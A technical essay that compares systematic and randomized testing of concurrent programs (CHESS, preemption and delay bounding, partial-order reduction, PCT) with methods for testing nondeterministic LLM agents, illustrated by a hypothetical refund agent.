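# What concurrency bug-hunting teaches about testing nondeterministic AI agents

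## Why concurrent programs and AI agents behave differently from run to run

Concurrent programs and AI agents can behave differently from run to run even when given the same input, a property computer scientists call nondeterminism. This breaks an assumption behind most software testing, that a program given the same input will do the same thing again. A concurrent program runs several threads, strands of execution that share the same memory, and the order in which the threads take their steps changes between runs. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions, calling tools such as a database search or a payment system, and reading the results. Its actions vary between runs largely because the software around the model picks each word partly at random.

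Researchers have studied nondeterministic bugs in concurrent programs for decades and have good tools for finding them, while agent testing is only a few years old. How much of the older work applies to agents depends on how similar the two kinds of variation are, and they are less similar than one would expect from the shared term "nondeterminism."

### A bug that needs bad timing

Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, give a small example of a common mistake. Two threads share a pointer `x`, which holds the memory address of some object, or the value null when there is no object. Thread A checks that `x` is not null and then prints the object. Thread B sets `x` to null. Thread B's one step can fall in three places:

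| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| B clears `x`; A checks `x` | A finds null and skips the printing. Correct. |
| A checks `x`; A prints; B clears `x` | A prints the object before it goes away. Correct. |
| A checks `x`; B clears `x`; A prints | A uses a pointer that no longer points to anything, and the program crashes. |

Each row is a schedule, meaning the order in which a program's threads execute their steps in one run. Burckhardt and colleagues define a concurrency bug as one that appears under some possible schedules but not all. A mistake that crashes the program under every schedule is an ordinary bug, and an ordinary test will find it.

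One of the three schedules here crashes, but far fewer than a third of runs will, because thread B's step has to land between thread A's check and its print, which may be a few billionths of a second apart. Real programs also have far more schedules than this one. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and real threads execute millions of steps.

The traditional way to look for such bugs is to stress test the program, running it for days or weeks under heavy load in the hope that a bad schedule turns up. Even when one does, the failure can be hard to reproduce. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) describes a Microsoft library whose nightly tests repeated each small scenario hundreds to millions of times. One night, a test hung after many months without failing. When the researchers isolated that test and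 ran it repeatedly in the ordinary way, it passed every time.

A flaky test is one that both passes and fails on the same version of the code. Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014) report in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* that such tests accounted for about 73,000 of the 1.6 million test failures Google saw on an average day. Google reran a failing test ten times and labeled it flaky if it passed at least once. That is sensible when the fault lies in the test, but a test that exposes the crash in the table would also pass on nearly every rerun, so it would be labeled flaky even though the bug is in the program. About a quarter of the fixes that Luo and colleagues examined changed the program, either as well as or instead of the test, and almost all of those changes repaired a real bug in the program.

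All of this assumes a way to tell a good run from a bad one, which testers call an oracle. Checking for a crash is one of the easiest oracles, because no one has to specify the correct output.

### One run of an agent

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why agents vary, uses the example of a customer-support agent that handles refunds. Suppose a customer disputes a refund on order A173. The harness, which is the ordinary code around the model, combines the agent's instructions, the conversation so far, the refund policy and a list of available tools into one long text and passes it to the model.

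The model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token $i$ in its vocabulary it computes a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises and more lopsided as it falls. Hydari and Iqbal's toy version has only four possible next tokens, each standing for a whole action. At $T = 1$, the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case to a human with probability 0.202, asks a clarifying question with probability 0.142, and denies the request with probability 0.019. The software then draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose slice of that interval contains it. So about one run in fifty denies the request at this point, without any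 component malfunctioning. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts that to about one in a thousand, and raising it to 2 increases it to about one in thirteen.

Suppose the draw selects the lookup. The harness reads the model's output as a tool call, runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the agent issues a refund, refuses one or hands the case over. The run's trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results. A decision point is a step at which the agent could have taken a different action.

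Token sampling is the best-known source of variation, but the inference engine, the software that runs the model on a provider's hardware, can also cause it. The engine groups requests from many users into batches, whose size depends on how many people are using the server at that moment. As Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores highest, so two runs may differ even at temperature 0, where the engine always takes the highest-scoring token. Customers can't see or control any of this.

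An agent's runs can also differ because the data behind its tools changes. An order that was "in transit" in the morning may have arrived by the afternoon, or somebody may have edited the refund policy, so the same action gets a different result. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this because, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed can't stop a web page or a database row from changing.

Timing can also change what an agent does. If the order database is slow, the harness may time out and retry, or escalate the case, and the agent then continues from a different point. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides some evidence that the infrastructure around agents affects their results, though it comes from coding and command-line tasks. The company kept the model, harness and tasks the same and varied only the computing resources available. The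 success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest one. Part of the difference came from fewer runs being terminated for exceeding their allowance, and the rest came from agents being able to use methods that need more resources. On one task, some models began by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which under tight limits used up the memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Anthropic's staff also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day and suspected slower responses at busy hours, but they did not measure that effect.

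Small differences between runs can grow large, because each output becomes part of the input to the next step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent on the same task, a small change to the web framework Django. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check", with nothing in the wording to suggest which would fail. The first run looked only inside one file, put its new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

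This variation isn't confined to odd cases. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that operates a computer, built on OpenAI's GPT-5 model. In ten attempts at each task, the agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times.

Oracles, which determine whether a run was correct, are also harder to find for agents. A payment record can show that money went to the wrong person, but it can't show whether a refusal was worded acceptably. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) observe in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that an agent may give different and equally acceptable answers to the same request, so a test cannot just compare the output with a stored answer. They add that many failures are visible only in the trajectory, the sequence of steps the agent took. If an agent skips the identity check but happens to pay the right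 customer, the payment record will not show the error.

### An adversary or a probability

So far, concurrent programs and AI agents look similar. Both have many possible executions, few of which are bad, and each run follows a different one. The most important difference for testing is how to think about the choices made during a run.

Nobody knows the probabilities of a thread scheduler's choices, because they depend on the processor, the load and whatever else the machine is doing. Musuvathi and colleagues note that even adding a line of debugging code can make a bad ordering drastically rarer. A failure rate from the tester's machine is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a customer's. The usual response is to ignore the probabilities and treat the scheduler as an adversary, assuming it will pick the worst order the program permits. On that view, one crashing schedule proves that the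 program has a bug, however unlikely the schedule is. The programmer then changes the code so that the bad order can no longer happen.

An agent's token choices do have probabilities, which the model computes at every step. The adversarial view is also nearly useless here, because the formula above never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero. Some engines discard the least likely tokens before sampling, but many strange sequences remain possible. An adversary who controlled the random draws could get most agents to do most of what their tools allow, including paying the wrong customer. Good and bad agents both have trajectories that fail, but those trajectories are less probable for good agents.

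Writers on agent testing have accordingly changed the question. For Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, it is whether the agent passes with sufficient probability, and his tests can return "inconclusive" when there have been too few runs to tell. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and requiring a minimum share of successes: 80%, say, for a task that ought to succeed 90% of the time, and 100% where safety is at stake. So for ordinary tasks the acceptable failure rate is above zero, which no one would say of the crash in the table. (Fifty successes out of fifty do not show that the failure rate is zero, of course, only that it is probably not large.)

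Bhardwaj says that flakiness is a defect in ordinary software and a feature of agents, which seems half right. Variation in how an agent phrases a question may well be harmless or useful, but a harness that mishandles a slow database has a bug, even if it is part of an agent.

In practice an agent run mixes both kinds of choice, and there is an established way to model such mixtures. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that computes the probability of reaching a given state in a mathematical model of a system. In one example, several processes flip coins until they agree on a value. The model assigns probabilities to the coin flips but leaves open the order in which the processes reach their shared counter, because that order has no known probability. (The paper calls only these open choices "nondeterministic", a narrower use of the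 word than the one above.) A typical use of the tool is to check whether the probability of reaching an unsafe state is below 0.1 for every way of settling the open choices. Token sampling resembles the coin flips. The actions of a customer trying to trick the agent, or someone else's edits to a database, are closer to the open choices, because no one can give trustworthy probabilities for them.

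### A refund agent that pays the wrong customer

In a much simplified, hypothetical example, an agent that handles refunds has exactly 20 decision points in every run. At each one, it takes a default action with probability 0.96, or one of two unusual actions with probability 0.02 each, regardless of its earlier actions. Its tools always give the same answers, so token sampling is the only source of variation.

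At step 4 the default is to look up the order by its number. One of the two unusual actions is to search by the customer's surname and take the first match, who may be a stranger. At step 13 the default is to compare the account on the order with the account of the person writing in, and one of the unusual actions is to skip that comparison. Either slip is harmless alone: the comparison catches a wrong match, and skipping it does no damage when the match was right. Whenever the agent makes both slips in one run, it pays the wrong customer. The probability of that is

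$$0.02 \times 0.02 = 0.0004,$$

or once in 2,500 runs on average. A company that handled 10,000 refunds a day would send about four of them to the wrong person, and whether it can live with that is a business decision more than a technical one.

The agent has $3^{20}$ possible trajectories, about 3.5 billion. Exactly one in nine of them contains both slips, but the failure hardly ever occurs when the agent runs, because 44% of runs follow the default at all 20 steps and most of the others depart from it only once or twice.

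With real agents, the number of steps varies, there may be hundreds of possible actions, and an unusual early choice usually changes the probabilities of everything after it, as happened in the two Django runs. The multiplication above works only because earlier choices in the example don't affect the probabilities of later ones.

There are three ways to look for a failure like this one. Musuvathi and colleagues, who work on threads, control the choices and enumerate executions systematically, up to some bound on how unusual an execution may be. Burckhardt and colleagues, also working on threads, make the choices at random, from a distribution that gives every run a known minimum chance of exposing a bug that depends on only a few orderings. Bjarnason and colleagues, who work on agents, leave the choices as they are, repeat the runs and measure how often the agent fails.

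## The case for enumerating executions up to a bound

A programmer learns very little from stress testing that finds no bugs. Musuvathi and Qadeer, in *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (2007), point out that even after days of stress testing, nobody knows what fraction of the possible schedules has been run, and that the fraction is probably very low. They propose having a test tool, instead of the operating system, decide which thread runs at each step. The tool tries a different schedule on every run and keeps track of what it has not yet tried. If the program is small enough, the tool eventually tries every schedule, so no bad one remains to be found. For a larger program, it can at least cover a set of schedules that the tester can describe exactly, such as every schedule that interrupts a thread at most twice.

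### Trying every schedule

The basic method, stateless model checking, goes back to VeriSoft, a tool Godefroid introduced in *Model Checking for Programming Languages using VeriSoft* (1997). Older model checkers worked on a simplified model of a system and stored every state they reached so they could recognize it if they reached it again. Godefroid wanted to check real C programs, where the state includes all the memory that can affect what happens next, which is far too much to store at every step. So VeriSoft keeps only the list of choices that led to the current point, instead of storing states. It returns to an earlier point by restarting the program and repeating the choices that led there.

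The part of the tool that makes the choices is a controlled scheduler, which lets one thread run at a time and holds back the rest. The search goes like this:

1. Run the program from the start. Wherever more than one thread could take the next step, pick one, and record both the pick and the alternatives.
2. When the run ends, check whether it was correct.
3. Go back through the record to the last point that still has an untried alternative.
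4. Restart the program, repeat the recorded choices up to that point, take the alternative and carry on as in step 1.
5. Stop when no untried alternatives remain.

In the earlier pointer example, suppose the scheduler picks thread A whenever it has a choice. In the first run A checks, A prints and B clears, which is correct. The most recent choice with an untried alternative comes right after A's check, where B could go instead. So in the second run A checks, B clears and A prints, and the program crashes. A third run, in which B goes first, would complete the search. It no longer matters that the gap between the check and the print is tiny, because the scheduler can hold thread A there indefinitely.

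VeriSoft limits the number of runs by making choices only at operations through which the parts of a program communicate, such as taking a lock or reading a shared variable. It treats everything a process does between two of these operations as part of one step, because the timing of that private work doesn't affect other processes. Godefroid tried the tool on a 2,500-line C program that controlled robots picking up objects from a table. The two collecting robots occasionally stopped suddenly, and the fault was extremely hard to reproduce. After a few minutes, VeriSoft produced a 29-step schedule in which one process got stuck in a loop while the others waited for it.

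A search that stores no states repeats much of its work. In a standard concurrency exercise, philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. Each needs two forks to eat, and if they all pick up the left fork first, they wait forever. With four philosophers, the full graph of states has 708 transitions, or steps from one state to another. Godefroid's simplest stateless search executed 386,816 transitions, repeating each of the 708 about 546 times on average.

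About ten years later, researchers at Microsoft built CHESS, which applies the method to threads that share memory. Musuvathi and colleagues ran it on the library test that had hung once after many months of passing. After 6,737 schedules and just over twenty seconds, CHESS found a deadlock, in which threads wait for each other forever. A second search finds it after the same number of schedules, and CHESS can also replay the schedule it saved to disk to reach the deadlock directly. A programmer can then step through the failing run in a debugger as often as necessary, which for a bug this rare is arguably as useful as finding it.

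CHESS controls thread scheduling through a thin layer of code between the program and the operating system's threading functions, of which Windows had more than 200. The layer has to capture every choice the system can make. For example, when two threads are waiting for the same lock, the system may give it to either one. If the layer misses that choice, CHESS can't replay it or try the alternative.

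### Steps whose order makes no difference

Much of the repetition in a stateless search comes from schedules that differ only in the order of independent steps. Two steps are independent if they lead to the same state in either order and neither can block or unblock the other. A search needs to try only one of the two orders.

Take a program in which both threads use `x`, which starts at 0, while each of the other variables belongs to a single thread:

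| Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|
| `x = 1` | `r = x` |
| `a = 1` | `b = 1` |

The four steps can interleave in six ways, but only the order of A's write to `x` and B's read of it affects the result. The write comes first in three of the schedules, which leaves `r` at 1, and the read comes first in the other three, which leaves `r` at 0. Two runs are therefore enough if the tool can pick one from each group.

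VeriSoft inferred which steps might interact from the structure of the program, before running it. This works poorly when a program decides only at run time which memory to use. If one thread writes to entry `i` of an array and another writes to entry `j`, the steps conflict only when `i` and `j` happen to be equal. Flanagan and Godefroid (2005), in *Dynamic partial-order reduction for model checking software*, got around this by looking at the steps after they have happened. On the program above, their method would go roughly as follows:

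1. The first run can use any order, so let thread A finish before B starts. The result is `r = 1`.
2. The tool looks back over the run for steps by different threads that touched the same variable, at least one of them writing to it. It finds the write and the read of `x`. Since the other order might give a different result, it marks the point just before the write as a place to try thread B.
3. The second run starts with thread B, and the result is `r = 0`. The same two steps conflict again, but the tool has already tried thread A at that point, so it has nothing left to do.

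Godefroid proved that, with VeriSoft's reduction, the search still reaches every deadlock and finds a violation of any assertion that can fail, provided the program has finitely many states and can never return to an earlier one. An assertion is a condition that the programmer has written into the code and expects to hold. On the dining philosophers problem, the search with this reduction explored fewer transitions than a search that stores every state. Programs whose threads constantly touch the same data benefit much less, because few of their steps are independent.

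### Interrupting threads only a few times

Even with these reductions, large programs have too many schedules to try. The usual fallback had been to limit the length of executions. Musuvathi and Qadeer argue that this suits systems that exchange messages but not threads that share memory, which may take thousands of steps before anything interesting happens. They proposed instead limiting the number of preemptions, which are switches away from a thread that could have continued. Switches the scheduler must make because a thread has finished or is waiting for a lock don't count, so the program can run to completion even with a bound of zero.

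The effect on the number of schedules is easy to work out for two threads of ten steps each that never block. With no preemptions, the scheduler can only decide which thread goes first, so there are 2 schedules. With exactly one preemption, the first thread stops after anywhere from one to nine steps, the other thread runs to its end, and the first one finishes. That makes 9 schedules for each choice of first thread, or 18. With exactly two, the first thread stops after one to nine steps, the second also stops after one to nine, and then the first finishes, followed by the second. That makes 81 for each choice, or 162. The total with at most two preemptions is

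$$2 + 18 + 162 = 182,$$

about one in a thousand of the 184,756 schedules. The saving becomes enormous as programs get longer. Two threads of 100 steps each have about $9 \times 10^{58}$ schedules, but only 19,802 with at most two preemptions.

Musuvathi and Qadeer prove a general upper bound. If a program has $n$ threads, each taking at most $k$ steps of which at most $b$ can block, then the number of executions with exactly $c$ preemptions is at most

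$$\binom{nk}{c}\,(nb+c)!$$

The first factor counts the ways to place $c$ preemptions among $nk$ steps, and the second counts the ways to order the resulting stretches of execution. The bound is loose. In the example above, $b = 1$ because a thread's end counts as a blocking step, and the formula gives 4,560 schedules with exactly two preemptions, but there are only 162. Even so, the bound shows that, for a fixed $c$, the number of schedules grows only polynomially with the length of the threads. It still grows very quickly with the number of threads and blocking steps.

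The algorithm tries all schedules with no preemptions, then all those with one, and so on. The first failing schedule it finds therefore has as few preemptions as possible, which makes the failure easier to understand. The crash in the pointer example needs exactly one preemption, between the check and the print.

This approach helps only if real bugs need few preemptions, and Musuvathi and Qadeer offer fairly good evidence that many do. They ran the search on five programs. It found seven known bugs, which the developers considered subtle, and nine previously unknown ones. Of these sixteen, three needed no preemption, seven needed one, five needed two and one needed three. One of the new bugs was in Dryad, a Microsoft system for spreading computations over many machines, where the main thread could delete a communication channel while a worker thread was still using it. The failing run had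 seven switches between threads, but only one was a preemption, which had to come just before the worker took a particular lock. A depth-first search with no limit on preemptions had not found the bug after a couple of hours.

They also measured how many of a program's states a search reaches when it limits the number of preemptions. For one queue, executions could contain at least 35 preemptions, but those with eleven or fewer reached every state, and those with eight or fewer reached 90%. They could measure this only on programs small enough to search completely, so the result may not hold for the large programs where a bound is most needed.

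### Departing from a default scheduler

With many threads, even one preemption leaves a lot of choices, because the scheduler can switch to any ready thread. In 2011 Emmi, Qadeer and Rakamarić introduced a tighter limit, delay bounding. *Concurrency Testing Using Controlled Schedulers* (Thomson, Donaldson and Betts, 2015) describes how it works. The tester first fixes a deterministic default scheduler, usually one that runs each thread until it finishes or blocks, then moves to the next in order of creation. A delay makes the scheduler skip the thread it would have run and take the next ready one. The delay bound limits the number of skips in a run.

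Thomson and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that starts three threads. Thread 1 sets `x` to 1 and then `y` to 1, thread 2 sets an unrelated variable, and thread 3 checks that `x` and `y` are equal. The program has 11 schedules with at most one preemption but only 4 with at most one delay. In those 4, the scheduler either follows the default throughout, skips thread 1 at the start, skips it between its two writes, or skips thread 2 once thread 1 has finished. If it skips thread 1 between the two writes, thread 3 runs its check while `x` is 1 and `y` is still 0, so the check fails.

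For the two threads of ten steps, the same rule gives these counts:

| Bound | Schedules within the preemption bound | Schedules within the delay bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 182 | 101 |
| None | 184,756 | 184,756 |

With two threads the difference is modest, but it grows with more threads, because a delay doesn't let the scheduler choose freely which thread runs next. For the same reason, delay bounding can miss a bug that preemption bounding finds at the same bound. If thread 2 in the example is a second copy of thread 1, the scheduler has to skip both copies to reach the check in time, which takes two delays. Each further copy requires one more delay, while a single preemption is always enough. Thomson and colleagues found little evidence that this is common in real programs.

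In one study's tests on 49 small programs with known bugs, bounded searches exposed 45 of the bugs, and 44 of those needed at most two preemptions. This supports the main claim behind preemption bounding, although another of the bugs reportedly needs at least five preemptions. However, a scheduler that picked threads at random found more bugs than preemption bounding did.

An agent has no threads to interrupt, but it often has a most likely next action. So if either bound has an analogue for agents, it is probably the limit on departures from a default.

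### What a finished search guarantees

If a search has tried every schedule with at most $c$ preemptions and none has failed, any remaining bug needs at least $c + 1$ preemptions to appear. No amount of stress testing can give this guarantee, and I think that is the best argument for enumeration.

The statement covers only one test with one fixed input, so the search can miss a bug that needs a different input, whatever the bound. Every run also has to end under every schedule, because a search that stores no states cannot detect that it has returned to an earlier one. The scheduler must be the only source of variation, so that the same schedule always leads to the same state. Thomson and colleagues explain that the tester therefore has to fix or model everything else, including user input, files and network packets. Finally, the oracle has to detect the failure when it happens. A thread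 that reads past the end of an array, for example, does not always crash.

CHESS originally interrupted threads only where they synchronize with each other, for instance by taking a lock. Musuvathi and Qadeer prove that this misses no deadlock or failed assertion within the bound, as long as CHESS also checks every run for data races. A data race occurs when two threads access the same variable, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing in the program forces an order on the accesses.

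Meeting these conditions can take a lot of work. CHESS records and replays clock readings and random numbers, but the tester must keep files and network data the same on every run. Thomson and colleagues had to leave out eight programs, which could have supplied 26 tests, because they used features that most tools don't control, such as network communication or multiple processes. Lincheck has similar limits. It is a current tool for Java and Kotlin programs that tries schedules with one preemption, then two, and so on. According to its documentation, Kotlin's *Model checking* (2026), Lincheck fixes the random seed and makes the clock return a constant value, so it may not simulate timeouts correctly. If the code under test tries to open a file or a network connection, Lincheck stops with an error. It also assumes that each thread's reads and writes take effect in the order written, but real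 processors and compilers sometimes reorder them.

The guarantee also doesn't include a probability that the remaining bugs will occur. Musuvathi and Qadeer suggest that a completed bound gives the programmer an estimate of this, but that seems too generous. The number of preemptions measures how complicated a failure is, and complicated failures are not always rarer than simple ones. The crash in the pointer example needs only one preemption but is very rare, while a bug that needs three preemptions, each of which can fall almost anywhere, could easily be more common.

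### Choosing data as well as schedules

The choices so far have been about which thread runs next, but an agent mostly chooses what to do. VeriSoft could handle some choices of this kind. Godefroid gave it an operation, `VS_toss(n)`, for simulating a program's environment. The operation returns any whole number from 0 to `n`, and the search tries each value, just as it tries each thread.

In principle, a tester could replace an agent's model with such an operation. In the refund example, every decision point has three possible actions, so `VS_toss(2)` would do. The search would then treat the model as an adversary and look for any sequence of actions that pays the wrong customer. It would soon find one, since the harness allows the agent to skip comparing the accounts. A harness that compared the accounts itself before every payment would pass. This would be a useful test of the harness,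 but it would not show how often the model makes the bad choices.

Trying every value becomes impractical when the data can be any number or any text. Khoshechin Jorshari, Kokologiannakis and colleagues, in *Optimal Concolic Dynamic Partial Order Reduction* (2025), avoid this by grouping the values that have the same effect on the program. Their tool, ConDpor, runs the program with an actual value and records each condition the program tests on that value. It then uses a constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions, to check whether another value would change the result of the test. If so, ConDpor explores that case too. At the same time, it applies partial-order reduction to the schedules.

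One of the paper's examples has four threads. One writes to `x`, one writes an unknown input to `y`, one reads `x`, and one reads `y` and checks whether it is 42. The four memory accesses can happen in 24 orders. In 12 of these, the last thread reads `y` before the input is written. In the other 12 it reads the input, which may or may not be 42, so each of those orders gives two cases. That makes 12 + 24 = 36 cases, even with all inputs other than 42 lumped together. But all that matters is whether the read of `x` comes before or after the write, and whether the last thread reads the initial 0, an input of 42 or some other input. That leaves 2 × 3 = 6 cases, and ConDpor explores each exactly once.

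Khoshechin Jorshari and colleagues prove that their method, ConDpor, misses no behavior of the program and never explores the same case twice. They compared it with a tool that tried every value separately, and restricted the data to three values to make the task feasible for that tool. Even so, on each of their synthetic test programs, the other tool ran out of time at some size that ConDpor could still handle. Testers have to mark each source of data in the program by hand to use ConDpor.

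ConDpor was tested on concurrent data structures, so applying it to an agent is only an analogy, and a fairly limited one. It could in principle group all the model outputs that a harness treats alike, such as every wording of the same clarifying question. But even a small difference in wording can change what the model does later, as in the two Django runs. To determine whether two wordings are equivalent, the constraint solver would have to analyze the model itself, which today's solvers cannot do for a network with billions of parameters.

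### Checking a language model's choices exactly

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) is probably the closest anyone has come to exhaustively checking a language model's decisions. It starts from a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an environment that lists the possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that a given action leads to each next state. A policy is a rule for choosing which action to take in each state, and here the policy is a language model.

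Their tool prompts the model with a written description of the starting state and gets back an action. It then adds every state that action could lead to and repeats the process for each new state until there are none left. The model's actions settle every open choice, leaving only probabilities, so the result is a Markov chain. The tool passes the chain to Storm, the model checker from the earlier coin-flipping example, which computes the exact probability of reaching a bad state.

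In one test, Gross and colleagues had five language models, all small enough to run on an ordinary computer, try to cross a frozen lake, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the models fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional program trained on the task. The fifth had a probability of exactly 0, but it could reach only four squares, too few to include a path to the goal. The property under test covered only falling in, so it could not reveal this failure.

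The method needs a small environment that someone has already described mathematically, because it queries the model about every state the policy can reach. The largest chain in these experiments had 691 states and took about eleven minutes. A small "reasoning" model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, took more than four hours on the frozen lake's 17 states and hit the five-hour limit on a simple stock-trading task. A customer database or the open web has far too many states, and nobody has a list of their transition probabilities.

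The policy also has to be memoryless, meaning that the model receives only the current state and not the history that led to it. This lets the tool query the model just once for each state. If the model also received its earlier actions, the tool would have to treat every different history as a separate state.

Fixed random seeds are necessary because the tool needs one definite action for each state. The program that Gross and colleagues used to run the models didn't give access to next-token probabilities, so they could not include the model's own randomness in the chain. The 0.96 therefore accounts only for the randomness of the slippery ice. It is exact for one fixed set of the model's answers, and a different seed could produce a different set. Gross and colleagues note that access to the token probabilities might remove this restriction, as two of them have already checked other kinds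 of randomized policies.

With those probabilities, a checker for the refund example would need to track only how many steps have passed, whether the agent has taken a possibly wrong match and, after step 13, whether it has also skipped the comparison. That comes to 38 states instead of 3.5 billion trajectories, and the checker could compute the failure probability of 0.0004 from those states without running the agent. A real agent's earlier actions do affect its later ones, so each state would have to contain the whole trajectory, and there would be at least as many states as trajectories.

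## The case for randomising the schedule by design

Enumerating schedules takes too long on many large programs, even with a bound on preemptions or delays. A controlled scheduler can pick schedules at random instead. It may run the same schedule twice, and the tester can never confirm that it has tried them all. But if the tester designs the random choices carefully, every run has a known minimum chance of exposing a bug of a given complexity. The tester can then work out how likely such a bug is to have escaped.

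### Why repeating a test may not be enough

Stress testing relies on chance too, but the operating system decides which thread runs next, so the tester doesn't control the odds. Xu, Wolff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concurrency Fuzzing of the Linux Kernel with eBPF* that operating systems schedule threads for fairness and speed, not to produce rare orderings. On one machine, the threads may also keep similar relative timing from run to run, so a million runs can mostly repeat a few schedules.

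Burckhardt and colleagues found that repeating a test can produce little variety in the order of events. They used a work-stealing queue, a data structure that lets idle threads take tasks from a busy one, and marked 14 events in the busy thread and 6 in a thread that steals from it. Each pair of events, one from each thread, can occur in either order, which gives 14 × 6 × 2 = 168 orderings. Stress testing covered no more than 20% of them and found no new ones after 8,192 runs.

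Xu and colleagues give the example of a Linux file system bug that never appeared in 10,000 runs under the normal scheduler, but that a controlled scheduler triggered in fewer than ten. *SysPro* (2026) also found that repetition failed, in this case on 19 bugs that involve several processes. The researchers reran the buggy processes together for two hours per bug and reproduced none of them. Their own tool reproduced 18, though it had the advantage of starting from bug reports.

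More runs help only if each one has a reasonable chance of failing. If the schedule that triggers a bug turns up once in a billion runs, a million runs have about a 0.1% chance of hitting it. A stress tester doesn't know how often that schedule turns up, and so can't tell whether a million clean runs are good evidence that the bug is absent. Yet *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that rerunning tests in a loop is the usual way to test Java programs with several threads.

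### Flipping a coin at every step

The simplest random scheduler picks one of the ready threads at every step, each with equal probability. Burckhardt and colleagues constructed a program on which this scheduler works very badly. The program has two variables, `a` and `b`, which both start nonzero. Thread 1 checks that `b` is not 0, does some unrelated work and then sets `a` to 0. Thread 2 checks that `a` is not 0, does some unrelated work and then sets `b` to 0.

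Thread 2's check fails only if thread 1 finishes before thread 2 takes its first step. If the unrelated work takes 20 steps, thread 1 has 22 steps, so the first 22 coin flips must all select thread 1. The probability is about one in 4.2 million, and each additional step halves it. Weighting the coin toward thread 1 would make this failure more likely, but it would make the mirror-image failure, in which thread 1's check fails, even rarer.

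A scheduler that ran one thread to its end before starting the other would trigger one of the two failures every time. The only random decision that matters here is which thread goes first, but the coin-flipping scheduler makes dozens of others that obscure its effect. Burckhardt and colleagues therefore designed a scheduler that makes very few random decisions.

### Bug depth

The number of scheduling decisions that matter depends on the bug. Burckhardt and colleagues define a bug's depth as the smallest number of ordering constraints that will trigger it. Each constraint requires one step to come before another, and all other steps can come in any order.

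| Bug | Constraints that trigger it | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Thread 2 uses an object that thread 1 creates | The use comes before the creation | 1 |
| The pointer example: A checks `x` and prints it, B clears it | A checks before B clears; B clears before A prints | 2 |
| Thread 1 takes lock `a`, then `b`; thread 2 takes `b`, then `a` | Thread 1 takes `a` before thread 2 does; thread 2 takes `b` before thread 1 does | 2 |
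| Thread 1 sets a "ready" flag too early, then creates an object; thread 2 uses the object if the flag is set | The flag is set before thread 2 reads it; the use comes before the creation | 2 |

The flag raises the depth because thread 2 would otherwise skip the faulty code. A deadlock in which n threads wait for each other in a circle has depth n.

A bug's depth is related to the number of preemptions it needs, but the two can differ. In these four examples, a bug of depth $d$ needs $d-1$ preemptions. Now suppose that thread 1 signals that an object is ready just before creating it, and that thread 2 waits for the signal. A single constraint is enough to trigger the bug, so its depth is 1, but the scheduler has to preempt thread 1 right after the signal.

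### Probabilistic concurrency testing

The scheduler that Burckhardt and colleagues built on this idea is called probabilistic concurrency testing, or PCT. The tester supplies the number of threads $n$, the maximum number of steps $k$ and the depth $d$ to aim for. Each run then goes as follows:

1. Give the threads random priorities, keeping $d-1$ lower priorities in reserve.
2. Pick $d-1$ random steps between 1 and $k$, and pair each with one of the reserved priorities.
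3. Always run the highest-priority thread that is able to continue.
4. On reaching one of the chosen steps, move the thread that has just taken it down to the reserved priority.

The pointer example has two threads and three steps. With $d = 2$, PCT triggers the crash if thread A starts with the higher priority and loses it right after its check. These events have probabilities 1/2 and 1/3, so the program crashes in one run out of six.

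The argument for larger programs is similar. If a bug has depth $d$, some list of $d$ constraints guarantees it, and each constraint makes one particular step wait for others. The thread that has to wait first needs to start with the lowest priority, which happens with probability $1/n$. It then runs only when no other thread can. For each of the other $d-1$ constraints, the waiting thread has to lose its priority just before the step in question. PCT draws the moment for each change from $k$ steps, so it picks the right one with probability $1/k$. The draws are independent, which gives

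$$\Pr[\text{one run finds the bug}] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n\,k^{d-1}}.$$

Burckhardt and colleagues imagine a second scheduler that is given the constraints and lowers each priority at exactly the right moment. They prove that this scheduler always triggers the bug, and that PCT produces the same schedule whenever its random draws match the second scheduler's choices. PCT can therefore trigger the bug without being given the constraints, so the tester doesn't need to know them.

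For a program with 4 threads, 1,000 steps and a bug of depth 2, the chance per run is at least

$$\frac{1}{4 \times 1{,}000} = \frac{1}{4{,}000}.$$

If the test can trigger a bug of depth 2, the chance of missing it in 12,000 independent runs is then at most $(1 - 1/4{,}000)^{12{,}000}$, or about 5%. This does not mean that a program has a 95% chance of being correct after 12,000 clean runs.

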